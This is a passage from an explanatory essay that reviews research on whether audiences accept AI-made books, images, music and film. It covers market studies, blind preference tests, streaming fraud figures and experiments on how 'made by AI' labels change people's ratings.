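The two economists define a book's quality as whatever makes people buy it. They measured it mainly by the number of customer ratings each book received, in a random sample of about 331,000 books, and checked the results against sales ranks and star ratings. The number of ratings is a fair stand-in for sales. In an older set of ebooks, its correlation with sales reached about 0.6 seven months after release, where 1 would be a perfect match.

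Older books have had longer to collect ratings, so Reimers and Waldfogel counted each book's ratings twice, two months apart, to measure how fast ratings build up at each age. They then used those rates to project each book's total six years after release. For a book released in December 2025, they predicted the six-year total from four months of ratings. They have since replaced "Quality" in the paper's title with "Usage", which is a better word because an excellent book of poems may have few readers.

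Average usage fell as the number of releases grew, but that doesn't mean there were fewer good books. Suppose ten new baking books came out in 2022. One had 1,000 readers, two had 200 each and seven had 10 each, an average of 147. In 2025 ten similar books come out and do equally well, along with twenty AI-written ones. Three of the AI books have 200 readers each and the other seventeen have two each. The average drops to about 70, and the typical book drops from 10 readers to 2. The best book still has 1,000 readers, but six books now have at least 200 instead of three, and the sixth-best book has 200 readers instead of 10.

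Amazon's figures closely fit this pattern. The book at a given rank, such as the 700th most popular of the month in its category, had more readers after 2022 than the book at that rank used to. But the growth in releases did not improve the top 200 books in each category and month, which supports Hoel's view that the best books have not got better.

### Which books contain AI, and who writes them?

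Reimers and Waldfogel also ran the first 1,000 words of about 48,000 of the books through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. They counted a book as AI-made if the program flagged any AI text there. The share of AI-made books was close to zero until the end of 2022 and passed 60% during 2025. AI-made books got about 61% fewer ratings than other books of the same category and month, and their average rating was about 0.2 stars lower.

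Most of that gap came from differences in who used AI. The researchers followed individual authors in eight narrow categories. More than 40% of the books by newcomers contained AI text, compared with about 10% of those by authors who had published before 2023. Among established authors, the less successful ones used it more. AI books from 2025 got about 78% fewer ratings than human-written books in this sample, but only about 29% fewer than the same author's human-written books. Even the 29% may not be due to AI alone, because authors may use it for the books they care least about.

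To estimate whether readers gained, Reimers and Waldfogel calculated consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its buyers and what they pay for it. They compared the surplus from all of each year's new books with the surplus from the human-written ones alone. AI books raised it by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. The 2025 figure could be as low as 3% or as high as 10%, depending on how readily readers accept one book in place of another. The estimate assumes that people would have written the same books without AI. Reimers and Waldfogel call the gain modest in the latest summary of their paper, and it is small compared with the tripling of releases. As with phone apps, most of the extra titles hardly found an audience.

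### Did the flood hurt other authors?

The readers' gain could still come at other authors' expense. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, focusing on self-published romance, crime, fantasy and similar fiction, where AI books compete most directly. They ran the full text of 14,419 novels through Pangram and matched the novels to daily sales records.

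Novels with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of titles but 12.1% of sales, and 10% of the best-selling 5% of titles. Their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by spring 2026. The best earner took in $643,000 from 80,431 copies, which shows that a book containing AI text can sell well, but not how much of it a person rewrote. AI text also reached the list of a major publisher, Hachette, which cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 after an outside analysis found it largely AI-generated.

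Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that such books dilute the market, leaving less money for each title. They note in their summary that the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew only ninefold. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the sample contains only books released since January 2023, so it starts with one quarter's novels and ends with more than three years' worth. Old novels that sell a copy now and then count as selling books but bring in little money, so the number of selling books would have grown faster than revenue even without AI.

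Revenue in a book's first 90 days is a fairer test. Among novels with no AI text, it fell in seven of eight genres between 2023 and 2025. It rose by 35% in fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, the genre where AI had arrived latest and was least common. The pattern fits dilution, but with only eight genres, a change in readers' tastes could also explain it. The researchers describe the evidence as associational.

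Reimers and Waldfogel found no such harm. Established authors released more books after 2023, and usage of human-written books stayed about the same. Both results can be true, because Reimers and Waldfogel looked at ratings across all of Amazon's categories, while the other study looked at earnings in the genres where newcomers can most easily imitate what sells. Readers may also gain from cheaper books while the people who write them earn less.

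### Images that sold at the same price

The best evidence on images comes from one of the largest marketplaces for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses, bloggers and journalists license. In December 2022 it announced that artists could sell AI-made images if they labelled them, but it still banned AI-made images featuring real brands, such as Starbucks or Chanel. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) could therefore compare markets that AI entered with similar markets that it couldn't enter.

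The newest estimates, in Goldberg's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026), are that the number of new images rose by 136% and total sales by 82%. But the number of new images made without AI fell by 15%, sales of them by 28%, and the number of artists making them by 29%. Some of the artists who stopped may have switched to AI instead of leaving.

The table applies these percentages to a market that would have had 100 new images and 100 sales without AI. It combines separate estimates, so the AI column is approximate.

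| | Without AI | With AI: human-made | With AI: AI-made | With AI: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New images | 100 | 85 | 151 | 236 |
| Sales | 100 | 72 | 110 | 182 |

AI images were about 64% of the new supply and 60% of the sales, so on average each one sold almost as often as a human-made image. AI novels did much worse. The marketplace charges the same for every image, and buyers could see the AI label and filter those images out, so neither lower prices nor unawareness explains the sales. This is some of the strongest evidence for the acceptance claim, at least for blog illustrations. However, the marketplace checks submissions for technical quality, so buyers never saw the worst attempts.

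Goldberg and Lam's measure of quality needs more caution. They trained a program on images from before the change to predict from a picture's features whether it would sell. Given one image that had sold and one that hadn't, it would pick the one that had sold about 72% of the time. By this measure, quality rose by 10% overall and by 2% among human-made images, which suggests that weaker artists left. But the program gives higher scores to pictures that resemble the successful ones of 2022, and image generators are good at imitating popular pictures, so an image could score well by being conventional.

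### What happened to the artists

Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a site for work in the style of Japanese comics. They found that illustrators who didn't adopt AI posted less after a popular image generator appeared. The drop was largest among those who drew characters that AI users also favoured, such as Pokémon. Comic artists were less affected. A comic's characters need to look the same in every panel, and AI had trouble with that, as Coca-Cola's changing truck showed.

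For artists who use AI, the evidence on quality is mixed. Earlier research by Zhou and Lee on an image-sharing platform found, in Goldberg and Lam's summary, that adopting AI raised both the quantity and the quality of artists' work, though this could be a selection effect. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with professional illustrators. AI got them to a decent picture sooner but made further effort less rewarding, and many accepted a worse final result to save time. If that is common, some mediocre AI-assisted pictures exist because professionals sensibly chose to stop early, and clients who paid for more hours might get better ones.

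### Trained writers against AI

Readers can also judge prose directly by comparing two passages. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. Each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of a famous author, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, got the same instructions, including 20 sample passages and a description of what should happen in the scene.

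The researchers then gave GPT-4o further training on the complete works of 30 living authors, making a separate version for each. In blind tests, the 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers chose between a human passage and an AI one. Nobody judged their own work.

| Judges | Question | Chose the AI passage, instructions only | Chose the AI passage, tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
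| Trained writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

The percentages for the untuned models are calculated from the paper's odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than they were. An odds ratio here is the odds that the AI passage is chosen divided by the odds that the human one is. When general readers chose the tuned model's writing 70% of the time, the odds were 70 to 30 for the AI and 30 to 70 for the human, or 2.33 and 0.43. The odds ratio is therefore about 5.4, although readers chose the AI passage only a little over twice as often as the human one. Likewise, the paper describes the trained writers as preferring human passages six- to eightfold over those from the untuned models, but they chose the human passages between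 two and a half and three times as often.

Tuning made the AI's prose more popular and harder to detect. Pangram identified 97% of the untuned passages as AI-written but only 3% of the tuned ones. The prose improved partly because it lost habits that trained readers disliked, especially clichés. The studies of Amazon relied on Pangram, so if some authors sell novels by tuned models, those studies may have counted them as human-written. Such novels would probably be among the better AI books. Pangram has since released newer versions, but nobody has published how well they detect tuned prose in whole novels.

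The result is good evidence that AI could match skilled writers at imitating a style over a page or so. It is weaker evidence about original writing, because the human writers were imitating someone else for $75 a passage, and the scene came from a description of one the famous author had written. General readers also barely agreed with one another about which passage was better. Tuning a model and generating 100,000 words typically cost $81, compared with the $25,000 the writers would have charged for a novel of that length, but someone would still have to turn the raw text into a book.

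### Larger tests and newer ones

More than 86,000 people took a 2026 New York Times quiz that paired human passages with AI ones, and they chose the AI passage 54% of the time, according to Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon. But the quiz had only five pairs, so, like the Xphone test, its result depends heavily on the choice of samples. In *AI or Humans?*, the blogger mleddy (2026) points out that Claude selected the human passages before writing its own versions. Not all of the human passages were especially good, and one was a modern poem that many readers would recognise.

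In August 2026, researchers at Villanova University published a test using whole short stories. Beijing News' *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026) reports that 1,682 readers took part, and that the test used three stories by human authors and three AI versions of the same stories. Darth Sahara's *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов* (2026) reports that readers found the ChatGPT versions better and more absorbing, especially when they believed a person had written them. Readers also couldn't tell the human and AI stories apart, according to dpa's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

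Three pairs are again very few, and the AI had a finished human story to work from. It didn't have to invent the characters or the plot, which is a large part of writing fiction. The test shows that AI can retell a story in a way that ordinary readers enjoy more than the original.

Readers often prefer AI prose in these blind tests, yet they buy fewer AI books. Length is probably one reason, since a passage or short story takes minutes to read, while a novel has to stay consistent and interesting for hours. Another is that trained researchers chose the instructions in the tests, while inexperienced authors produce many of the AI books on Amazon. A large blind comparison of complete novels by 2026 models and professional novelists would help to show how much each reason matters, but nobody has published one yet.

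### Better stories that resemble one another

Comparing one passage with another can't show whether many AI-assisted authors are writing much the same thing. Doshi and Hauser raised this problem in 2024, in a study that gave some writers story ideas from AI. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) summarises their finding that readers judged the individual stories written with these ideas more creative, but that the stories resembled one another more.

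Doshi and Hauser's finding has held up in later experiments with other tasks. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which each human essay added two to eight times as much variety to the whole collection as an essay by GPT-4. In the newest test, *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (November 2026), a large group of online participants wrote stories and invented scientific hypotheses with different amounts of AI help. AI improved the individual pieces and saved effort, but the variety of the whole collection fell as more people used it. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) cautions that in much of this research people had little back-and-forth with the AI, whereas an author working on a novel may reject or rewrite most of its suggestions.

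AI companies' models also still have recognisable styles. For *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), researchers generated short stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models and asked other AI models to identify the source of each text. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Human readers may miss these styles in a single story, but an editor who reads hundreds of submissions might notice them.

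Market data are less clear-cut. Goldberg found that AI images clustered around similar subjects and styles, while artists working without AI moved into niches. But the 2025 version of the research also found that the variety of new images rose by 28% to 35%, since a much larger collection can include more subjects and styles even if many of its images are alike.

Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how much of each novel consists of rare phrases that already appear in a few earlier books. The share was 41.6% for best-selling AI novels, 37.2% for best-selling self-published novels with no AI text, and 19.1% for books that had won or been nominated for major literary awards. The AI novels were the least original by this measure, but the human bestsellers were far closer to them than to the award winners and nominees. Readers of romance and crime often want a familiar kind of story, which AI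 is well suited to supply.

In the November 2026 experiment, variety held up better when people worked with the AI in smaller steps and when the AI agents did not all follow the same approach.

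## Can AI make music and film that audiences choose?

Readers liked AI prose in short blind tests but bought few AI novels, perhaps partly because a novel has to hold their interest for hours. A song lasts a few minutes, so AI has less time to go wrong. Streaming services also record every play, so researchers can compare what people say about AI music with what they listen to.

### Half of the uploads, a few percent of the plays

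The French streaming service Deezer has used its own software since early 2025 to detect fully AI-generated songs. Its figures for October 2026 come from Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). The earlier figures come from Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025) and a statement that Deezer (2025) issued two months later.

| Date | Fully AI-made songs received per day | Share of daily uploads | Share of all plays | Share of those plays judged fraudulent |
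|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Over 30,000 | 28% | | |
| November 2025 | Over 50,000 | 34% | About 0.5% | Up to 70% |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | 1% to 3% | Up to 85% (in 2025) |

Fraud explains much of the gap between uploads and listening. Streaming services pay musicians based on how often their songs are played, so a fraudster can upload songs and use software to play them. A million plays of one unknown song would look suspicious, but a thousand plays each of a thousand songs are harder to spot, and AI can generate that many songs for almost nothing. The software plays songs regardless of quality, so the fraudster has no reason to pick the best ones. The number of uploads is therefore poor evidence of how good AI music can be.

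If 85% of plays of AI songs on Deezer are fraudulent, genuine plays of those songs make up about 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays on the service. The same calculation for November 2025 gives about 0.15%, so the genuine share may have stayed flat or as much as tripled in a year.

Deezer helps keep that share low by leaving the AI songs it detects out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, so listeners rarely come across one by accident. New songs also compete with decades of older music, whoever made them, so a fairer test would be AI songs' share of plays among new releases.

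Many AI songs seem to have no audience. PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*, a Hungarian report from July 2026, says that Deezer now deletes AI songs that nobody has played for six months, along with those used for fraud.

Deezer sells its detection software to other companies, so it benefits if people worry about a flood of AI music. But *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) reports a similar pattern at Apple Music, where about a third of new uploads are synthetic and get less than 0.5% of listening.

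Uploaders' own labels would miss much AI music. *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (Euronews, 2026) covers a study which found that AI had made or helped to make nearly 40% of the songs released worldwide in July 2026. *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds* (Kielty, 2026) reports that uploaders had labelled about a third of those songs as human-made. That is roughly 13% of all new releases.

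In October 2026, more than 53,000 people joined Deezer from other services, and nearly 57% of them already had at least one fully AI-made song in their playlists, according to *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026). In a survey published with that figure, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. If the two groups are alike, at least 31% of users have an AI song without knowing it. But one song is enough to be counted in the 57%, and some of these people may have saved a playlist that somebody else made.

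### Can listeners tell the difference?

In October 2025 the polling company Ipsos played three songs to 9,000 adults in eight countries and asked them which, if any, were entirely AI-made. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports that all three were rock. AI had made two of them, and the third came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. Deezer, which paid for the survey, announced that 97% of people couldn't tell the difference.

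O'Brien explains in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* that Deezer counted anyone who got even one of the three songs wrong as having failed. Someone guessing at random would get all three right 12.5% of the time, but only 3% of participants did, which suggests that something about these particular songs misled them.

O'Brien played the same songs to ten people. One got all three right, and 13 of the 30 guesses (43%) were correct, which can't be distinguished from chance. Several people found one AI song so obviously artificial that they suspected a trick and guessed it was real. Deezer's participants may have reasoned the same way. With only three songs, one such mistake can change the result a lot.

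*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger collection. It paired human-made songs with ones that ordinary users had made on Suno, a popular song generator. Listeners picked out the AI song 53% of the time, Scientific American reports, which is close to guessing. They did better when the two songs were similar in style. That makes sense, because someone comparing a country ballad with a techno track mostly hears the difference in genre. Listeners who explained their choices mainly mentioned the voices and technical details of the sound.

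These tests show that AI songs no longer have faults that ordinary listeners reliably notice, but they don't show that the songs are good. For example, listeners may be unable to tell a dull AI song from a dull song by an amateur band, and dislike both.

### Which songs do people prefer?

Researchers have to ask listeners which songs they prefer to measure quality. In *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025) had 2,500 people make 15,000 comparisons using songs from 12 AI systems. *TuneJury* (2026) reports that in these votes, versions 3 and 3.5 of Suno ranked above a set of human recordings. Those recordings came from Jamendo, a site where mostly independent musicians share their work for free, so the result does not show how Suno compares with the stars whose songs fill most playlists.

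Suno has since reached version 6, and the newer blind tests mostly compare one AI system with another. In *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026), 50 people with music-making experience compared songs from Qwen-Music, a Chinese system, with songs from its rivals. They preferred Qwen-Music to Suno 5 in 55.4% of votes but were almost evenly split between it and Suno 5.5 (50.3% to 49.7%).

*YuE2* (2026) describes a similar test of a system of the same name. Its makers generated eight versions of each song and picked the best. Experts preferred these songs to Suno 4.5's and rated them about level with Suno 5's, but they preferred Suno 6's. Suno has therefore improved over several versions since the ones that beat the Jamendo musicians, and its current songs would probably win by more.

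Experts did not always prefer the songs with better audio quality. In a version of the test where the makers chose between two attempts, experts preferred YuE2's audio quality to that of all six rival systems, but preferred its songs overall in only two of the six comparisons.

In *Melody or Machine* (2025), listeners heard pairs of songs and chose the one that sounded more realistic. Songs from the AI systems Riffusion and Udio scored higher than human-made songs. Some of these listeners probably took "realistic" to mean polished, since even a rough home recording is real music.

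Music for relaxation or exercise also has to change how people feel. MIT Media Lab's *What Listeners Feel vs. What They Say* summarises research by Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2026), who tested calm and upbeat music. Human-composed music was better at producing the intended emotion, even among listeners who said they preferred the AI music. A company that sells meditation music could therefore choose less effective tracks by asking customers which ones they like.

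People may also enjoy a song without endorsing it. University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026) describes three studies by Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe. When asked in general, 88% of people said they preferred human-made music. After a minute of listening, they rated an AI song as highly as the same song labelled human-made, but they were 15% to 25% less willing to endorse the AI song, for example by sharing it or looking up the artist. Musicians depend on fans who do these things, so equal ratings in a listening test can overstate how well an AI act would do.

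### Three acts from 2025

The best-known AI musicians had audiences of very different kinds.

The Velvet Sundown released three albums of psychedelic rock in 2025. Its songs appeared in Discover Weekly, a playlist that Spotify generates automatically for each user (Michigan Public, 2025). AI in Arabia's *AI artists are topping the charts weekly* reports that the band has 1.4 million monthly listeners. Spotify counts anyone who has played at least one song in the past 28 days, so the number includes people who heard a song because Spotify chose it for them. The band later described itself as a synthetic project "guided by human creative direction", according to TechRepublic's *The Rising Challenge of Spotting AI-Generated Music*.

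Xania Monet is a character created by the songwriter Telisha Jones, who uses Suno for the music and has said that she writes the lyrics herself. AI in Arabia reports that Monet's *How Was I Supposed to Know?* was streamed 17 million times in the United States and reached number 30 on a Billboard chart of songs played on adult R&B radio. Pulse Nigeria's *AI-generated song tops global iTunes chart* (2026) reports that another Monet song, *Let Go, Let God*, reached number 21 on Billboard's gospel chart. Monet is the strongest of the 2025 cases because radio stations had to decide to play *How Was I Supposed to Know?*, but hers is also the case in which a person is known to have contributed the most.

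Breaking Rust got the most attention. Its song *Walk My Walk* was number one on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart for the week of 8 November 2025, according to WDEF's *AI Country Song Hits Number One On Billboard Chart*. The Needle Drop's *AI-generated country song tops Billboard chart* reports that it stayed there for three weeks, ahead of a song by Ella Langley.

That chart counts only paid downloads. Most people now stream their music, so a few thousand sales can be enough for first place. At $1.29 each, 3,000 downloads would cost $3,870, so one determined person could buy a number one. The newsletter Generative AI Art makes the same point about the iTunes charts, where bulk purchases can lift a song that few people stream. There is no sign that anyone did this for Breaking Rust, but its place on the chart is very weak evidence that country fans in general liked the song.

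WDEF reports that *Walk My Walk* has 3.6 million plays on Spotify and that its maker has 2.3 million monthly listeners, which is fewer than two plays of the song per listener. That looks more like curiosity than a large fan base. Spotify credits the song to a person, Aubierre Rivaldo Taylor, but the credit doesn't show how much of it Taylor wrote.

### Bigger hits in 2026

AI music has since had much larger successes. *Let Me Be*, by an AI act called The Second Voice, passed 200 million streams worldwide, over 50 times as many as *Walk My Walk* had in November 2025. TurnTable Charts' *The Biggest African Song of 2026 Isn't Human* (2026) calls it the biggest African record of the year so far. The song spent nine weeks on Nigeria's official chart and peaked at number 28. It had 5.54 million streams in Nigeria, so more than 97% of its streams came from other countries.

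In August the music site Stereogum reported that an executive at the company Treblo appeared to have confirmed that AI generated *Rubberz*, a hit for the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin. That would make it the first AI-generated song on the Hot 100, Billboard's main American chart. The Hot 100 combines streams, radio play and sales, so it is much harder to enter with a few thousand downloads than a chart based on sales alone. The article, *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot* (2026), also calls the song "genuinely terrible". Fenix Flexin already had fans as a member of the group Shoreline Mafia, an advantage that an unknown AI act would lack.

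A folk-pop song by a singer called Jacub topped Spotify's rankings in Sweden in January. Milmo (2026), in *Partly AI-generated folk-pop hit barred from Sweden's official charts*, reports that the country's official chart excluded the song when it emerged that it was partly AI-made. Swedes were still playing the song, since the exclusion was about how it was made.

These hits show that AI-made songs can be popular, since large numbers of people chose to play them or at least didn't skip them. They are less impressive relative to the number of AI-made songs. Deezer alone detected more than 42 million between January 2025 and August 2026, so even a success rate of one in ten million would produce four hits.

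### One scene in a Netflix series

There is much less evidence on film than on music, and much of it concerns single shots in otherwise ordinary productions. The usual example is *El Eternauta*, an Argentine science-fiction series that Netflix released in 2025. Its makers used generative AI for a scene of a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. Ted Sarandos, Netflix's co-chief executive, told investors that July that the team had finished the scene ten times faster than it could have with conventional effects, which the series could not have afforded.

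Sarandos had a reason to impress investors, but his claim is modest. The alternative was a cheaper scene or none, so AI didn't have to beat the best effects studio. AI doesn't explain the popularity of *El Eternauta*, because people watch six episodes for the story and the actors. But the example does show that a professional production can include an AI-made shot without spoiling the series for a paying audience.

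### Films made mostly with AI

*Critterz*, an animated film about forest creatures, is more ambitious. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was lending the production its tools and computing power. The makers had a budget of under $30 million and hoped to finish in about nine months instead of three years, in time for the Cannes film festival in May 2026.

People still had a large part in the plan. Writers worked on the script, actors were to voice the characters, and artists were to draw sketches for the AI to develop. If families love such a film, the script and the voices will deserve much of the credit, as the trucks and the music did in Coca-Cola's commercials. A low budget and a short schedule are evidence about cost, but ticket sales, reviews and the share of viewers who watch to the end would show whether audiences want the film.

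### Why a long scene is harder than a short clip

A feature film is difficult for AI because the usual method is to generate many short clips and join them. A ten-minute conversation needs the same two faces, coats and kitchen in every clip, and any of them can change from one clip to the next. AI had the same trouble, on a much smaller scale, keeping Coca-Cola's truck and comic characters consistent.

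In July 2026, the best AI agent tested still fell short of a client's standard on a one-minute animated tree-care advertisement in the Remote Labor Index.

Making enough footage is no longer the main obstacle to an AI-made feature film. A 90-minute film would take 1,080 five-second clips. If a team had to generate 350 clips for each one it kept, as Coca-Cola's specialists may have done, it would need 378,000. Five people working at the specialists' speed could generate that many in about 160 days, which is quick for a feature film. But a drama follows the same people for an hour and a half, so each clip must fit the ones before it, and the team would have to reject many that looked good on their own. Coca-Cola didn't have this problem to the same degree, because it could cut from a seal to a sloth without anyone expecting the two to match.

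## How much of the dislike comes from knowing that AI made the work?

System1 did not mention AI to the viewers who gave Coca-Cola's 2024 remake top marks, while many of the people who attacked the film online knew the company had used AI. The critics may have noticed flaws that the viewers missed, or they may have been reacting to the use of AI itself. Researchers can separate the two explanations by showing people identical work and changing only what they say about who or what made it.

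### The label effect and the quality gap

Suppose Ana asks some customers to rate two unlabelled posters out of 10. They give the AI-made poster a 7 and the one Ana made a 6. She then shows the AI-made poster to two new groups. The group told that a designer made it gives it a 7, and the group told that AI made it gives it a 5.5.

quality gap = 7 − 6 = 1 point in AI's favour

label effect = 7 − 5.5 = 1.5 points against AI

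If both posters were honestly labeled, Ana's would probably win by half a point. Anyone who saw only that result would wrongly conclude that AI makes worse posters. Manav Raj, who helped run the largest set of label experiments, stresses in PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* that the experiments don't show how well AI writes.

Porter and Machery (2024) measured both the quality gap and the effect of the label using poetry. Participants rated ten poems on a seven-point scale, five by human poets, including Chaucer, Shakespeare and T. S. Eliot, and five by ChatGPT 3.5 in the style of other poets. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed the data. The 230 people who didn't know who had written the poems gave the AI ones 5.30 and the human ones 4.18, a gap of 1.12 points. Another 466 people were told either that a named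 poet had written the poems or that an AI program had, and ratings were 0.81 points higher with the poet's name. If the two figures can simply be combined, accurate labels would have cut AI's lead to about 0.3 points.

Both figures come from only five poems on each side, and many readers probably find ChatGPT's verse easier than Chaucer's 600-year-old English. Some of the 0.81 points may reflect Shakespeare's fame rather than his being human.

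### Experiments on stories and pictures

The online appendix to Raj, Berg and Seamans's *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) describes 16 experiments with about 27,000 Americans. Each person read a short piece of creative writing and was told that either AI or a person had written it. Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works, reports that the AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average. That would reduce a score of 5 out of 7 to about 4.7.

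The effect of an AI label is small enough that single experiments sometimes did not detect it. In one with 2,755 readers, the label lowered enjoyment but had no clear effect on ratings of quality or creativity. The researchers also tried to change the size of the penalty by replacing human characters with aliens, having people read articles about AI's abilities, and giving the AI a name and a gender, but none of these changes had a consistent effect.

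One experiment used five stories by human authors that had won prizes in contests held between 2018 and 2022. Labeling them as AI-written lowered their appeal by 0.39 points. Telling readers that a person had written the story with AI's help lowered it by the same amount.

In another experiment, 864 people could give up a 10-cent bonus to read a second piece, and the label made no significant difference to how many did. This is only weak evidence that the penalty disappears when money is involved, because ten cents is very little and the plain AI label had no clear effect on the story's appeal there either.

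*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable label effect, but its results are compatible with those of the larger project. Each of its 254 participants read one of two 200-word stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The average rating was 4.72 with a human label and 4.52 with an AI label. That drop of about 4% is close to the 6.2% in the larger project, and Todasco and Cesare acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect an effect of this size. The stories with no author line scored lowest, at 4.37, which also suggests that much of the variation was chance.

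The label had a much larger effect on how long people thought the story had taken to write. They typically guessed 148 minutes when it was labeled as human-written and 6 minutes when the same story was labeled as AI-written. Readers who guessed a longer time tended to enjoy the story more, even if they thought AI had written it.

*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (2023) describes an experiment in which 119 people each rated 28 images with randomly assigned labels. The AI label lowered ratings by 0.18 points on average. The drop was larger for how skilful an image seemed (0.30) and largest for how expensive it seemed (0.45).

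de Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, combined the results of dozens of such studies. The AI label had a small negative effect on how people perceived the work's colours and shapes, a small one on how much they liked it, and a moderate one on how much meaning they found in it. Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, adds that the effect was weaker among younger people, and also weaker in laboratories and galleries than online. Many of the experiments presented AI as an independent artist, which de Rooij thinks may provoke stronger reactions than the way artists actually use it.

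### People assume that what they like is human

Outside experiments, art often has no reliable label, so people guess whether AI made it. In late 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten asked its readers to sort 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-made, into human and AI work. Chen and colleagues analysed the answers of 11,123 people. People were 22 percentage points more likely to call their favourite picture human-made than expected from their other answers and other people's opinions of the picture.

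Among the people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made picture as their favourite, not far below the 52% expected from random choice. Four fifths of that group believed a person had made it. The blog's readers are unusually interested in AI, and its author had removed pictures with obvious defects, which made the test harder than ordinary browsing. Still, the result shows how somebody can sincerely dislike AI art while admiring quite a lot of it. If people credit the good pictures to humans, they will base their opinion of AI mostly on the bad ones.

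Book reviewers do this too. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. Some reviewers had evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist, but others used "AI-generated" as a general insult for shallow writing. The book that drew this suspicion most often still had 4.1 stars. A complaint that a work "looks like AI" can therefore be a judgment of its quality, and is weak evidence that AI made it.

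### Does the effect fade as people get used to AI?

Knowing that AI made the work seems to matter less to people who use AI themselves, and the strongest evidence for this comes from programmers. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels. Almost 98% of the engineers used AI to write code themselves. Saying that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to how they rated the code or its author. Butler and colleagues also describe a study at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers who did not use AI rated people who did as less competent, while reviewers who used it showed almost no such bias.

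People who choose to use AI probably liked it more to begin with, so familiarity may not explain why the bias disappeared in China. That objection is weaker at Microsoft, where nearly everyone uses AI. But Microsoft sells AI coding tools, and some engineers may not have noticed the label, a line in a short description of the code. Code also differs from poetry because a reviewer mainly wants it to work.

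Familiarity seems to matter in music too. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* summarises experiments in which an AI label made people like classical pieces less but had no consistent effect on how much they liked electronic music, where listeners already expect machines.

The evidence that the dislike is fading is weaker for fiction and art. Raj and colleagues found that the penalty persisted from March 2023 to June 2024, and that people who knew AI tools well were not consistently more forgiving. De Rooij suspects that the bias is temporary, like early hostility to photography, partly because younger people showed less of it. But Gen Z viewers gave Coca-Cola's 2025 film low scores and complained about AI more than older viewers did, which is a reason to doubt this. Repeating one experiment every year with similar people would be a better test than comparing age groups.

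### What people say in surveys

*Shoppers turn against AI adverts as small firms count the cost* (Retail Times, 2026) reports two British polls. *What do Steam fans really think about AI in games?*, a newsletter by Carless, the founder of the analysis firm GameDiscoverCo, reports a survey of gamers. Quantic Foundry (2025), which studies what motivates gamers, reports another.

| Who paid for or ran it | Who answered | What they said |
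|---|---|---|
| Sherwen Studios, using the polling firm Censuswide | 2,000 UK adults | One in five would not trust a product picture made by AI |
| Photoroom, a photo-editing company | British consumers | 55% trust an online marketplace less if its product pictures look generated or heavily edited, and 31% trust a brand less because of visible AI marketing |
| GameDiscoverCo, which sells data to games companies | About 3,800 Steam players, summer 2026 | Of games with an AI disclosure, 43% have no big issue with buying them, 26% are neutral and 31% are negative |
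| Quantic Foundry | 1,799 gamers, late 2025 | 85% have a negative attitude to generative AI in games, and 63% chose the most negative answer |

The shoppers were asked about trust, and they have a practical reason to distrust an AI-generated picture of a coat, because the coat that arrives may look different. So their answer is not evidence that a fifth of Britons would dislike an AI-made cartoon. The article also quotes a man who says that small firms are giving up on AI pictures. He may be right, but he profits if they do, because his app lets businesses book photographers.

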